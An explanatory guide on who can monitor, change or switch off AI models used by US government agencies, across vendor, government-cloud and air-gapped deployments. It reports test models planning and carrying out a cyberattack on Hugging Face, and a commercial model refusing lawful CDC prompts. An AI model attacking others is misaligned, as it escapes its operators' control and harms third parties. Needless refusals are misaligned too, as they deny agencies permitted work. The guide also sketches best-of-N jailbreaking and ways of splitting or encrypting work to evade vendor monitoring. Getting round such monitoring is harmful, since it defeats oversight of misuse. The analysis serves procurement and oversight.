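# Who can switch off an AI model that a government runs: vendor services, government clouds and air-gapped networks

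## What an off switch is, and the three ways a government runs an AI model

An off switch, for an AI model that a government uses, is any power to stop the model from working, whether for everybody, for one user or for one kind of task. The models in question are mostly large language models: programs that companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train on very large amounts of text, and that then answer questions, write code and, with access to other software, carry out tasks. American agencies buy them, and no longer only for office work. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, a press release, names eight companies, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services among them, that have agreed to put their AI on the department's classified networks. (The Department of Defense has gone by the name Department of War since September 2025.)

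A government agency does not want a supplier to be able to halt its work, but the supplier may want to halt uses that it has forbidden or thinks dangerous. In 2026 the Department of War excluded Anthropic from its systems, partly on the ground that the company might disable its model, Claude, during military operations. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the government later backed away from that claim because Anthropic turned out not to have the access it would need to do so. This mistake is easy to make without a clear picture of the system's parts.

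### The parts of a deployed model

A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, that are set during training. Anyone who has the file and enough suitable computers can run the model without help from the vendor, the company that trained it. Running the model does not change the file. The court noted that Anthropic cannot patch a Claude model the way a software company patches a word processor. It has to train a new model and replace the old one with it.

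A prompt is whatever the user sends to the model, such as a question, an instruction or documents to summarise. An agency's prompts often contain sensitive material, so anyone who can read the prompts can follow the agency's work.

Vendors limit what a model will do, and the commercial version of Claude has three layers of these limits. In the deepest layer, the vendor trains the model to refuse certain requests. This tendency to refuse is stored in the model's weights, so every copy of the weights file carries it. The training is imperfect, and a model can still give answers its trainers didn't want.

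The vendor may run classifiers alongside the model. These are separate programs that score prompts or answers for forbidden use, then block them or only log them. OpenAI calls its technical safeguards, including classifiers, a safety stack. Because a classifier is not part of the model's weights, whoever controls the computers ultimately decides whether it stays on.

The outermost layer is the usage policy, a list of things the customer promises not to do with the model. The policy is part of the contract and does not technically block misuse. It works if the customer keeps the promise, or if somebody finds out that the customer has broken it.

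### The parties

A separate company, the cloud operator, often runs the computers for the vendor's model. It owns or manages the data centre and the platform that hosts the model. A third company, the integrator, may build the model into the agency's own software and hold the main contract. The *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025), published by the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which sets the military's rules for cloud computing, gives an example. Company A sells software that runs on company B's platform in company C's data centre, and DISA applies its requirements to all three. The company with the government contract is responsible for the compliance of the companies beneath it.

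A vendor's model can therefore run inside an agency with which the vendor has little direct contact. The Decoder's *Pentagon pushes AI companies to deploy unrestricted models on classified military networks* reports that Claude reached classified networks this way, through third-party providers. To enforce a term of its policy there, the vendor may have to go through the integrator's contract.

On the government's side, an authorising official accepts the security risk of running a system. For commercial clouds, the military splits this work into two steps. First, an authorising official at DISA grants a provisional authorisation to a particular cloud service, not to the company as a whole. Then the authorising official at the agency that wants to use the service weighs the risk to the agency's own information and grants an authority to operate. Neither step is quick. Tucker (2026), in *The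 US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, reported that an OpenAI product went through months of security testing before the Pentagon approved it even for unclassified work.

These officials also hold an off switch. The DISA official can revoke a provisional authorisation if the operator stops meeting its security duties, and a service built on another may lose its authorisation if the underlying service loses its own. A model could therefore become unusable because of a lapse by a company that neither trained it nor sold it. DISA calls revocation an extreme measure and promises to work with the operator first.

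The last group is the agency's users and the administrators who manage their accounts and network. Any of them can stop using a model without anyone's consent, and an administrator can also block it for everyone else.

### Seeing, changing and revoking

People who say that a vendor "controls" its model may mean any of three powers.

Seeing use means reading the prompts and answers, or at least logs and scores that a program produces from them. Changing the model means replacing the weights or altering the safeguards around them, for instance by making a classifier stricter. Revoking access means stopping somebody from sending prompts, by closing an account, shutting down a server or deleting the weights.

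One party can hold any of these without the others. The monitor on Claude Gov, Anthropic's version for national security customers, records a risk score for each prompt but cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot read the scores. Conversely, a company that can close an account but cannot read what passes through it has a working off switch but cannot tell on its own when to use it.

OpenAI claims some of each power over its models on classified systems. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a cloud-only deployment with a safety stack that OpenAI runs, classifiers that it can update, and engineers with security clearances who work alongside the government. The company also reserves the right to terminate the contract if the government breaks the terms. OpenAI first published this account the day after reaching the deal, and much of it concerns what the arrangement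 "will enable" the company to do. The account is good evidence of what OpenAI believed it had negotiated, but it cannot establish whether the controls work that way on a running classified system.

"Stopping" a model needs the same care, because the word covers several different events:

- A full stop leaves the model answering nobody, or nobody in the agency.
- A block on one use leaves the rest running. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that Claude refused some of its prompts, because the agency was using the general commercial model and not one tailored to government work. Nothing in the court record suggests that anyone had meant to obstruct the agency, and Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem.
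- An end to updates stops nothing on the day. The agency keeps the model it has, which falls further behind newer ones and, if the classifiers also go without updates, behind newer ways of getting around them.
- A legal right to terminate entitles a party to end the contract. Somebody still has to carry it out. A vendor that hosts the model can do so from its own premises, while a vendor whose customer holds the weights depends on the customer to delete them.

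If a contract lets the vendor "suspend the service", the phrase could mean more than one of these, so a procurement officer should ask which one is meant.

### Three places to run the model

The simplest arrangement is the vendor-hosted service, in which the model and its weights stay on computers that the vendor controls. The agency's software sends prompts over a network, through an interface called an API, and gets answers back.

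The second arrangement uses a government cloud, where the model runs on a commercial operator's machines in data centres that the operator reserves for government work. The vendor's role can range from running the safeguards every day to only handing over the weights. If the operator and the vendor are different companies, each may have powers that the other lacks.

In the third, the agency has a copy of the model on an air-gapped network, which has no connection to outside networks. Data and software enter only by controlled transfer, so a vendor cannot send the model a command from its own offices.

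Real deployments do not always match their labels. Microsoft opened OpenAI's models to customers of Azure Government, its government cloud, in June 2023. The models ran in Microsoft's ordinary commercial cloud, as SiliconANGLE (2023) reported, and customers' queries travelled there over an encrypted private connection. An agency could truthfully say that it worked in a government cloud even though every prompt it sent to the model left that cloud.

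### The security levels

Vendors and officials usually describe a deployment by its security level, and two scales are common. One comes from FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, which assesses commercial clouds for the whole federal government. FedRAMP says its High level is for the most sensitive unclassified data, where a loss could do severe or catastrophic harm. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026) describes new certification classes, in which B, C and D replace Low, Moderate and High. FedScoop reports that the new rules become mandatory on 1 January 2027, so both sets of names will be in use for a while.

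The military has its own scale, the Impact Levels, which adds requirements to FedRAMP's. The table's entries for these levels follow DISA's January 2025 guide.

| Level | Data it covers | How military users reach it |
|---|---|---|
| FedRAMP High | The most sensitive unclassified data, across the federal government | Not a military level |
| Impact Level 4 | Controlled unclassified information, which the law or government policy requires agencies to protect | Mainly NIPRNet, the military's unclassified network |
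| Impact Level 5 | Controlled information that needs more protection, and unclassified national security systems | Mainly NIPRNet |
| Impact Level 6 | Classified information up to Secret | SIPRNet, the military's Secret network, or another approved circuit |
| Top Secret | Classified information above Secret | Outside the guide; the intelligence agencies offer clouds at this level |

Press releases also mention an Impact Level 7. DISA's guide has no such level, and Breaking Defense (2026) calls it a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems. DISA has updated the guide since January 2025. *What Is DoD Impact Level 4?* (2026), a page by Knox Systems, a company in the industry, cites a December 2025 edition that defines Level 4 the same way.

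Both scales grade how well a cloud protects data, and a buyer can learn very little from them about who can stop the model. DISA checks a service's availability only against FedRAMP's baseline, so an agency that needs a stronger guarantee must write it into the contract. Claude had authorisation for FedRAMP High and for Impact Levels 4 and 5 from June 2025, but civilian agencies still began to cut it off in February 2026.

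### Why "cloud" does not settle who has access

A classified cloud can itself be air-gapped, so the levels do not match the arrangements one to one. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, says that in 2014 it opened the first air-gapped commercial cloud accredited for classified work. DefenseScoop's *Microsoft deploys GPT-4 large language model for Pentagon use* (2024) reports that Microsoft put OpenAI's GPT-4 into an isolated Top Secret cloud in May 2024, but that Pentagon officials still had to wait for accreditation before they could use it. A Microsoft executive said that no major language model had run fully separated from the internet before, Fortune (2024) reported.

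At Impact Level 6, DISA requires the operator to dedicate the entire infrastructure to government work and keep it separate from its other systems. The same company still builds both this infrastructure and the commercial product, and the guide expects them to be identical or nearly identical.

An air-gapped cloud still has an operator. On its page about the Top Secret cloud, AWS promises complete physical and network isolation, along with round-the-clock support from US citizens with clearances. An air gap keeps outsiders out, but it has no effect on a cleared engineer inside, who may work for the cloud operator, the integrator or, under a deal like OpenAI's, the vendor. A reader who knows that a system runs in the cloud and is air-gapped still does not know who can switch it off.

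### Four questions for any deployment

The solution is to ask who holds each particular power instead of relying on the labels. Each answer should name an organisation, and preferably a job title within it.

1. Who holds the weights? The answer should cover every copy, including backups and any copy in the hands of an integrator. A party with the file and the computers can keep the model running after everyone else has withdrawn.

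2. Who sees the prompts? Logs and risk scores count as well as the full text. So does the question of who may look at them, because a vendor's program can do the logging on a system where no employee of the vendor can open the log.

3. Who can replace the model or its classifiers? A party that can install a new version can change what the model refuses without ever turning it off. On a closed network somebody must also approve the transfer and carry it in, and that person has a veto over updates.

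4. Who can stop it, and how fast? This one needs a separate answer for a full stop and for a block on a single use, and it needs a figure in minutes, days or months. When President Trump ordered agencies to drop Anthropic's products in February 2026, the Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude immediately. The Department of War's chief information officer gave the department's components 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from their systems. In September Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported that the move on the classified side was still not complete.

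## Assess a vendor-hosted service

A vendor that runs the model on its own computers can stop it without anyone's help. How much the vendor can see depends on the product, the contract and sometimes the model. Both OpenAI and Anthropic changed their terms during 2026.

### The path of a request

Suppose an analyst at a civilian agency asks a model to summarise inspection reports. The analyst's software sends the text to the vendor with a credential, usually an API key, which is a long password that identifies the agency's account. The vendor's servers check the key, run classifiers on the prompt, pass the prompt to the model and return the answer, which classifiers may also check. The servers may also log the prompt and the answer.

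The agency controls the first part of this path. Its network proxy, a server that all outgoing traffic passes through, can record the request or block it. Some software also keeps its own record. In Claude for Government, Anthropic's product for public agencies, the desktop application writes an audit log of the model's actions to the user's disk. According to Anthropic's *Security and data handling*, this log never leaves the device.

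The vendor's simplest off switch is the check on the customer's access key. Once the vendor disables a key, every request that uses it fails. A working key may also give access to only some models. For example, if a customer has an agreement that Anthropic will store none of its prompts, Anthropic's strongest models reject its requests until the customer turns on storage for the part of its account that sends them, according to Anthropic's instructions for administrators.

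A classifier can block a single prompt while the account stays open. A blocked prompt may look the same to the analyst as a refusal by the model itself. The vendor can retune a classifier or exempt a customer from it, but may have to offer a different model if the model was trained to refuse.

### What the vendor keeps

By default, OpenAI keeps logs of API use for up to 30 days to look for abuse. The logs can hold prompts, answers and classifier results. Some features also need to store data to work, and that data can be kept longer. Saved conversations, for example, remain until the customer deletes them. An agency that asks only about the abuse logs will miss the data these features store.

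Anthropic uses the term Covered Models for models whose capabilities it thinks would make misuse more dangerous. They include the Fable models, which are on general sale, and the Mythos models, which only approved partners can use. Anthropic's *Covered Models* requires prompts and answers to be kept for at least 30 days, even when the customer reaches the model through another company's cloud. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, no employee can read these conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open one if, for example, an automated system flags it, and they cannot alter the log of their access.

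Google's logging rules depend on the model and the contract. For most of its own models, Google Cloud logs prompts only when a classifier flags suspicious activity for review. It may keep those prompts for up to 90 days, and authorised employees may read them. Customers with a Google Cloud Master Agreement, which is separate from the online terms, are exempt from this logging by default. Google's platform also offers models from Anthropic and OpenAI. For the most capable of these, Google logs every prompt and answer and keeps them for up to 30 days. The 90-day rule is less intrusive for most users because it covers only suspicious prompts.

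Claude for Government keeps much less. Conversations stay on the user's device, while the service passes each request to the model and records only metadata (facts about the request, not its text). Anthropic's *Bringing Claude Code and Claude Cowork to government* says that two people must approve any sensitive operation on the company's side. According to Anthropic's *Claude for government*, the product runs inside the FedRAMP High boundary of Palantir, a software contractor. A lapse in Palantir's authorisation could therefore affect an agency that thinks of Anthropic as its only supplier.

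Anthropic promises in a guide for public-sector customers that Claude for Government receives the latest commercial models. The product stores no prompts, but Anthropic applies the 30-day rule to Covered Models on every platform that offers them. If an agency gets a Fable model through Claude for Government, the two rules conflict, and the agency should get written confirmation of which one applies before it sends anything sensitive.

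### What zero retention removes

Under a zero data retention agreement, the vendor does not store a prompt after processing it. The text still passes through the vendor's computers, and automated checks still run on it.

These agreements have exceptions. OpenAI approves customers individually and reserves the right to make a model ineligible for a particular customer, with written notice. It may then keep the prompts that its classifiers flag and let staff read them, if it considers this reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe misuse. Anthropic's agreements cover the text but not the classifiers' results, which it keeps to enforce its usage policy.

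Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention* lists the settings a customer has to manage to keep Google from retaining its data. Gemini models cache data for up to 24 hours unless the customer turns caching off. A feature that lets the model consult Google Search stores queries for up to three days, and a similar one for Google Maps stores prompts for 30 days. A customer can't use either feature without this storage.

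Vendors have a reason to resist zero retention for their strongest models, because some misuse can't be detected from a single prompt. Anthropic's example is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping one gets through. A system can't detect this pattern if it discards each prompt after checking it. Anthropic therefore required retention for Mythos-class models from 9 June 2026, and customers who could not accept that had to stay on older models.

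Many customers found this hard to accept, especially in regulated industries. Both companies have since designed systems in which software examines the stored text but the vendor's staff don't. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) calls its version Private Safety Processing:

1. The prompts stay on infrastructure that the customer controls, or in OpenAI's storage under encryption keys that only the customer holds.
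2. An automated system looks for patterns across related prompts.
3. If it finds one, OpenAI learns the category and severity of the problem. The customer gets the full alert.
4. The customer can appeal against any action, and can choose to show OpenAI the relevant text.

Anthropic's equivalent keeps the data in the customer's own cloud account. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes how flags go directly to the customer, whose staff review them. The company planned to introduce this system in phases from autumn 2026, and in the meantime offered eligible customers zero data retention on its Fable models.

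Both designs suit a bank that worries about a rogue employee or a stolen password. They work less well for an agency whose own leaders have ordered a forbidden use, because the alert goes to the institution that gave the order. In OpenAI's design, the company also receives a category and a severity score, but these may not be enough to tell an attack from authorised defensive work.

A vendor that retains no customer data can still switch off the model. Anthropic's classifiers and enforcement systems still apply to all traffic under its temporary arrangement for Fable, and the company may change or withdraw that arrangement.

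| Service | Text kept by default | How a customer can reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's API | Prompts and answers, up to 30 days, plus whatever a feature stores | Zero retention, with OpenAI's approval |
| Anthropic's Fable models | Prompts and answers, at least 30 days | Temporary zero retention for eligible customers, then storage in the customer's own cloud |
| Most of Google's own models | Suspicious prompts, up to 90 days, plus caches of up to 24 hours | A Master Agreement removes the abuse logging; the customer turns off caching |
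| The most capable Anthropic and OpenAI models on Google Cloud | All prompts and answers, up to 30 days | Zero retention, if the model's vendor approves |
| Claude for Government | None; metadata only | Not needed |

### How a vendor suspends an account

Under Google's terms, a classifier flags some prompts, and an authorised employee may then read them and ask the customer for an explanation. If the customer does not fix the problem, or if the abuse is severe or keeps happening, Google may suspend or terminate access. The suspension or termination can extend to Google's other cloud services, so an agency that keeps its databases with Google could lose access to those too. The terms give no deadline for the customer's reply. An agency should negotiate one, and should name the official whom Google must reach before it acts.

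Under OpenAI's new design, a government agency that appeals a flag may have to show OpenAI the text it had arranged to keep from the company. If it isn't free to share that text, it has to argue its case without the evidence. Mistaken flags are a normal part of the system. Anthropic accepts that human reviewers still add value by clearing false positives, and it designed its new safeguards so that the customer's staff can do this work.

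A vendor can also suspend an agency for misuse by someone else. Anthropic reports that some of the misuse it has seen involved credentials stolen from business customers. If someone steals an agency's key and uses it for an attack, the traffic appears to come from the agency, and disabling the key stops both the attacker and the agency's own work. Using a different key for each system limits the damage.

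### Updates that the agency did not ask for

An agency can avoid some changes by requesting a specific version of a model. OpenAI offers many models under dated names, such as the GPT-5.5 version of 23 April 2026. Software that requests a dated version keeps getting it after newer ones appear, which is important if the agency has tested only the dated version.

This works only as long as the vendor keeps the version running. OpenAI shut down its entire Videos API, a service for generating video, on 24 September 2026. A customer without the weights can't keep a retired model or service running. With Claude for Government, Anthropic supplies new models, though an agency's administrators can choose which ones each group of staff may use.

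Even if the model version is fixed, the vendor can change the classifiers at any time. In a related case in June 2026, Fable 5 drew a backlash because it had silently downgraded some requests (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic defended the restrictions partly on national security grounds, saying it did not want foreign adversaries to use Claude to improve their own AI chips. It also said the vast majority of coding and machine-learning work was unaffected, but it still changed course. A silent downgrade is harder for an agency to deal with than a refusal, because the agency may not notice that the answer is worse. An agency can catch some of these changes by running the same test prompts every week and comparing the results.

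New models may also come with limits on who can use them. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, customers first needed clearance from the US government, Roytburg and Nolan (2026) reported. For its next model, Astra, OpenAI planned to give only a handful of partners the most advanced cybersecurity capabilities, according to Fortune (2026). Two agencies that buy a model with the same name could therefore get different capabilities.

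### The CDC's refused prompts

In 2025, the general commercial version of Claude refused prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). A public health agency has ordinary reasons to ask about dangerous diseases, but a model that serves the general public can't easily distinguish such an agency from other users. This probably explains the refusals, though the court order does not describe the refused prompts.

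The fix took some time. Anthropic began exchanging emails with the Department of War about contract terms in December 2025, and described the issue as almost resolved in one of them.

The government's lawyers repeatedly cited the episode in 2026 when they defended the exclusion of Anthropic. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found nothing in the record to suggest that the CDC was unhappy with the solution. The episode is poor evidence of sabotage, but it shows that a vendor's ordinary settings can interrupt lawful government work without anyone deciding to do so, and that the agency may need the vendor to fix the problem.

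A contract alone may not prevent this. Anthropic has written exceptions to its general usage policy for selected government agencies, but changing the policy does not by itself change the model or its classifiers. Before signing, a procurement officer can ask the vendor to run a sample of the agency's real prompts on the exact version and settings the agency will get.

### When vendors have cut customers off

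Anthropic has stopped firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party from using Claude. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that this cost the company several hundred million dollars in revenue, and that the Department of War had designated some of the firms as Chinese military companies. He had strong reason at the time to stress the company's loyalty to the United States. Even so, the case suggests that a vendor will close profitable accounts because of who the customer is linked to, whatever the customer's prompts contain.

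OpenAI's threat reports of 2025 and 2026 also cover bans on accounts with apparent links to state bodies. Those links are inferred, since state operators rarely sign up under their own names. Neither company's bans are good evidence of how it would treat its own government. Microsoft's decision to cut off an Israeli military unit is a closer parallel, because that customer belonged to a friendly state.

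A government can also make the vendor switch off a model. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic an export-control directive. eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington* reports that this effectively forced the company to deactivate Fable 5 and Mythos 5 three days after their launch. A single order was enough because Anthropic controlled the service that everyone was using. Anthropic now lists both models as available again.

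OpenAI's pauses in 2026 were different because the company was worried about its own models. In July, models it was testing planned and carried out a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks. Fortune (2026) reported in August that this was the first time OpenAI had paused any part of its AI development over safety. A pause in training delays the next model, but it doesn't necessarily affect the models that customers already use.

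The pause that OpenAI announced in September was broader. The Press Trust of India reported that it covered training, evaluation and inference with tool use for OpenAI's most capable models. Inference means running a model to answer requests, and tool use means letting it act through other software. If the pause applied to customers, an agency could still have used a model to answer questions but not to carry out tasks. However, press coverage mostly described it as a pause in training, and it is unclear whether any government customer lost a service.

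The uncertainty matters because many officials use these products. OpenAI says more than one million government employees have access to ChatGPT, and it has extended eligibility to a public-sector workforce of about 23 million. An agency that runs automated tasks on a vendor's newest model should ask whether a safety pause would apply to it and whether an older model would take over.

### What the vendor can miss

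A vendor has to detect a particular use before it can stop it. Anthropic warns that in the most sophisticated misuse, tasks can be spread across many sessions and accounts so that no single account shows the whole plan, and this is its main argument for keeping data. An agency could try to hide a forbidden project by dividing the work in the same way, or by encrypting its records with keys the vendor doesn't have.

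Intermediaries make this harder. Anthropic's *API and data retention* explains that when a customer reaches Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google's platform, the cloud provider, not Anthropic, is the data processor. For Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Google requires customers to share their prompts and answers with Anthropic for abuse monitoring, which lets Anthropic see some of the use it would otherwise miss. If a contractor puts several agencies on one account, the vendor may not know which agency sent a prompt, and suspending the account cuts off all of them.

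Agencies have their own worries about relying on a vendor. Semafor described how an agency could pay for a model and only later learn that the vendor forbids its intended use. In 2026, staff at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) feared losing Claude altogether, although their own government, not the vendor, was cutting off access. The email telling employees to stop using Claude said that ChatGPT and Google's Gemini were still available. One FDA employee told NOTUS that Claude had no substitute for serious scientific work and that the decision would wipe out 18 months of effort. The agency had spent a year training its reviewers to write prompts for the model.

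## Assess a government cloud

In a government cloud, the cloud operator has most of the powers that a vendor has in its own service. The operator runs the computers, checks the agency's credentials and decides what to log. The vendor still trains the model and can attach conditions to its use, but it often can't see whether anyone follows them.

The operators document their unclassified regions (groups of data centres that an operator runs as one unit) in some detail. They publish much less about their classified regions, so a buyer has to ask the operator about those.

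### What the vendor hands over

Amazon Bedrock is the AWS service that lets customers use models from several companies. In GovCloud, its government cloud for unclassified work, AWS offers models from Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI as well as its own. According to AWS's *Data protection*, a vendor delivers its model to AWS, which copies the software into a separate account for that vendor in each region. Bedrock staff own and operate the account. The vendor has no access to it, so it can't read the logs, prompts or answers.

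Because AWS checks the credentials, Anthropic also loses its simplest way to cut off an agency on Bedrock, which is to disable a key. It would have to ask AWS to cut the agency off, or stop supplying AWS altogether. Whether AWS would have to comply depends on a contract between the two companies, to which the agency is not a party. The agency can still ask AWS how long it may keep running the copy it already has if Anthropic withdraws.

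OpenAI's models on Azure work in much the same way. Microsoft hosts them in its own environment, separate from every service OpenAI runs, and promises that OpenAI cannot access the prompts or answers. In 2023 Azure Government customers' prompts still went to Microsoft's commercial cloud, but Microsoft now processes them inside the government cloud, in Arizona and Virginia.

This separation does not exist when the cloud operator sells its own model. An agency that uses Gemini on Google's cloud, or Nova on Amazon's, deals with one company that has both the vendor's and the operator's powers.

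### Who monitors use in an unclassified region

AWS changed its description of abuse monitoring on Bedrock twice in 2026. An older version of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* described fully automated monitoring. Classifiers scored prompts and answers, and AWS might share statistics from them with the vendor, but it did not store the text or have people read it.

In June, AWS introduced a setting that let it keep customers' prompts and share them with the model's vendor, and it required customers to accept this to use certain models. Securosis, a security analyst firm, objected that regulated organisations had chosen AWS's Bedrock service over the vendor's own because the vendor never saw their data. AWS has since backed away from sharing. According to AWS's *Data retention*, it does not currently pass customers' text to vendors. AWS's own staff carry out any human review that a vendor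 requires.

How much traffic AWS keeps now depends on the model. It keeps none for older models such as Claude Opus 4.8. For most OpenAI models, a classifier flags some traffic, which AWS keeps for up to 30 days and analyses automatically. For Anthropic's Fable models, AWS keeps all traffic for up to 30 days, and its staff may read what a classifier flags. These rules also apply to government customers. AWS (2026) brought Fable 5.1 to GovCloud on 1 September and noted that the model carries extra policies on retention, safety review and access wherever a customer uses it.

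An agency that refuses the monitoring can't use the Fable models, because every request fails with an error until the agency opts in to human review. The agency's headquarters can set a policy that forbids opting in across all its offices' accounts. An official who does this to protect privacy will switch off the Fable models for the whole agency, perhaps without meaning to. The opt-in setting applies to one region at a time, and GovCloud has two, so an administrator has to check both.

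Customers can apply for an exemption from the 30-day retention rule. AWS decides for each account and model in coordination with the vendor, so Anthropic has a say in who may use Fable without retention, even though it can't read the prompts. Customers who qualify for Anthropic's new safeguards programme are exempt until 31 December 2026. After that the rule will apply to them again, though AWS plans to let them keep the data in their own storage under their own encryption keys.

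The rules differ again on Google's cloud, where customers must share their Fable 5 prompts with Anthropic. Google Cloud and the model's vendor both run automated tools over the logs for models of this kind. An agency that wants to keep its prompts from Anthropic should choose both its cloud and its model carefully.

Azure Government leaves more monitoring to the customer. In its commercial cloud, Microsoft looks for recurring signs of abuse. If it finds any, AI models may review a sample of the prompts and answers, and authorised Microsoft employees may read them too. In Azure Government, Microsoft does not enable all of these features, and it does not say which are missing. It makes the agency responsible for detecting and dealing with misuse. The filters that block harmful content stay on by default, and an agency has to apply to Microsoft to change them.

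In 2025 Microsoft stated that no feature of its OpenAI service stored customers' data in Azure Government. Human reviewers in the commercial cloud work from stored prompts, so Microsoft's staff may have had no prompts to read in Azure Government.

A commercial customer can also apply to turn off storage and human review. If Microsoft agrees, the customer can confirm the change by checking that ContentLogging is set to false in the account's settings. Automated review may continue. If it finds severe or repeated abuse, Microsoft may limit the customer's access or ask the customer to accept human review to avoid a later suspension.

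Under the Azure Government arrangement, fewer outsiders can read the agency's prompts. This appeals to a procurement officer, but it should worry an overseer because it leaves the agency to police its own leaders.

Automatic filters also stop some legitimate work. A government user on Bedrock can run into limits in the model's training, the vendor's usage policy and the platform's abuse detection. AWS concedes that these safeguards can't distinguish malicious intent from a legitimate need, such as a police analyst's need to read threatening messages. An agency whose request is refused has to find out which of these limits caused the refusal, because AWS can't retrain Claude and Anthropic can't adjust AWS's systems.

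### Who can withdraw a model

An agency can lose access to its model because it missed an email. When AWS's systems detect a possible violation of its rules, AWS emails the address on the customer's account to ask for an explanation. It may suspend access to a model, or to all of Bedrock, if the customer breaks the rules or doesn't answer. If a contractor opened the account and no longer reads that mailbox, the agency may not learn of the problem until the model stops.

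The agency can also switch off a model itself. AWS publishes a short access policy that denies all use of a named model, and an administrator can apply it without asking anyone. To get access to a model, a GovCloud customer has to use a linked account in Amazon's ordinary commercial cloud. Whoever manages that account therefore helps decide which models the agency can have, although none of the agency's prompts pass through it.

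Every model also has an end date. In Azure Government, Microsoft sets it at 18 months after the model's launch in the commercial cloud. Models usually reach the government cloud later, so agencies get less than 18 months of use.

| Time | What happens in Azure Government |
|---|---|
| 12 months after commercial launch | New customers can no longer get the model |
| About 90 days before retirement | Customers can test the replacement, but only in the commercial cloud |
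| At least 60 days before retirement | Microsoft sends the first notice |
| About 30 days before retirement | The replacement arrives in the government cloud; Microsoft sends a second notice |
| 18 months after commercial launch | The model stops answering |

What happens on the last day depends on how the agency pays. If it pays by use, Microsoft automatically moves it to the replacement model, provided that model is available in the same region. For example, GPT-4.1 automatically replaced a version of GPT-4o that retired on 31 March 2026. The agency's software keeps running, but on a model that the agency may not have tested. If the agency has reserved computing capacity, Microsoft doesn't move it automatically, and its requests fail if it hasn't switched models by the last day.

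A month is a short time to test a replacement, since the Pentagon has spent months on security tests of a single product. But Microsoft promises to keep a model's weights fixed until it retires the model, so an agency can rely on its own test results for longer than it could with a model that the vendor replaces at will.

### Classified regions

All three operators offer language models at the Secret and Top Secret levels. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock launches with Claude 3.5 Sonnet* announced Bedrock in Amazon's Top Secret cloud, and AWS's *Amazon Bedrock is now available* (2025) reports that AWS added a Secret region in November 2025, with a version of Claude Gov. According to Microsoft (2025), DISA authorised Microsoft's OpenAI service for Secret data in February 2025. The service also received authorisation for Microsoft's Top Secret cloud, under the intelligence agencies' own security directive.

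The vendor probably has no more access in these regions than in the unclassified ones, because AWS describes the same closed accounts for every region that offers Bedrock. The court's finding that Anthropic has no back door into Claude on national security systems is consistent with this.

An agency will find it harder to establish how abuse monitoring works in a government cloud. AWS's rules on flagged prompts come from its general documentation, which warns that services vary by region. AWS promised not to retain customers' content in its Top Secret cloud or share it with any vendor, but made that promise before Anthropic released the Fable models. If AWS brought a Fable model into that cloud, the promise would conflict with its current practice of keeping all Fable prompts and answers for up to 30 days. An agency should settle which rule would apply before the model arrives.

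At these levels, Google offers an air-gapped version of its cloud, which Google Cloud says is authorised for Secret and Top Secret missions and can run Gemini. Palmer (2025), a Google vice president, announced its authorisation for Impact Level 6. Google operates the system for some customers and others operate it themselves, which affects who controls the weights day to day.

The *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped Service Specific Terms* give Google several rights over a system it may be unable to reach. A customer that operates its own system must install each new release within 30 days of Google's notice and restrict the models to the few people who need access. Google may suspend the models at once if the customer fails to guard them, or if Google suspects that the customer is reverse-engineering them or building a competing product. A government customer must stop using the models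 and delete them when its order ends.

Many of these rights protect Google's property. When the agency operates the system, Google also depends on the agency to put them into effect. Google can announce a suspension, but one of the agency's administrators has to carry it out. Google can change the rules more easily than the software, because the terms let it update the list of prohibited uses.

### OpenAI's agreement with the Department of War

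With these standard products, a vendor such as OpenAI has only a small role after it delivers a model, but OpenAI says it negotiated a much larger one for the Pentagon's classified networks. It announced the deal late on 27 February 2026, hours after President Trump told agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI strikes deal with Pentagon following Claude blacklisting* (2026) reported that the two sides had not yet signed a formal contract.

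OpenAI rules out three uses: mass surveillance inside the United States, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as a "social credit" system. To keep the department from using its models in these ways, it relies on its cloud-only deployment, its safety stack, its cleared staff and its right to terminate the contract. OpenAI says it does not put the models on edge devices, meaning computers inside equipment such as drones and aircraft. It also says it keeps full discretion over the safety stack, does not supply a version without safeguards, and will have cleared safety researchers "in the loop" alongside its engineers.

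On 2 March OpenAI published an addition to the contract. It also reported an assurance that the department's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement.

The published contract wording is weaker than OpenAI's summary of it. The department may use the system for all lawful purposes. The model may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law or department policy requires human control, so the ban depends on what the policy requires. The published clauses do not mention classifiers, the safety stack or OpenAI's discretion over them. Those rights may appear elsewhere in the contract, but OpenAI's statements are the only public evidence for them.

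OpenAI also says the contract holds the department to today's laws and policies, even if the government later changes them. The published wording ties only one rule, the directive on autonomous weapons, to a dated version.

The March addition to OpenAI's clause fixed a weakness. The original clause barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, which left room to argue about what counts as a constraint. The new wording bars deliberate tracking of Americans, including with personal data that the government has bought, but it still covers only intentional surveillance. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic had warned the department that a model could collect more information about Americans than its user intended. OpenAI's clause does not clearly cover such accidental collection.

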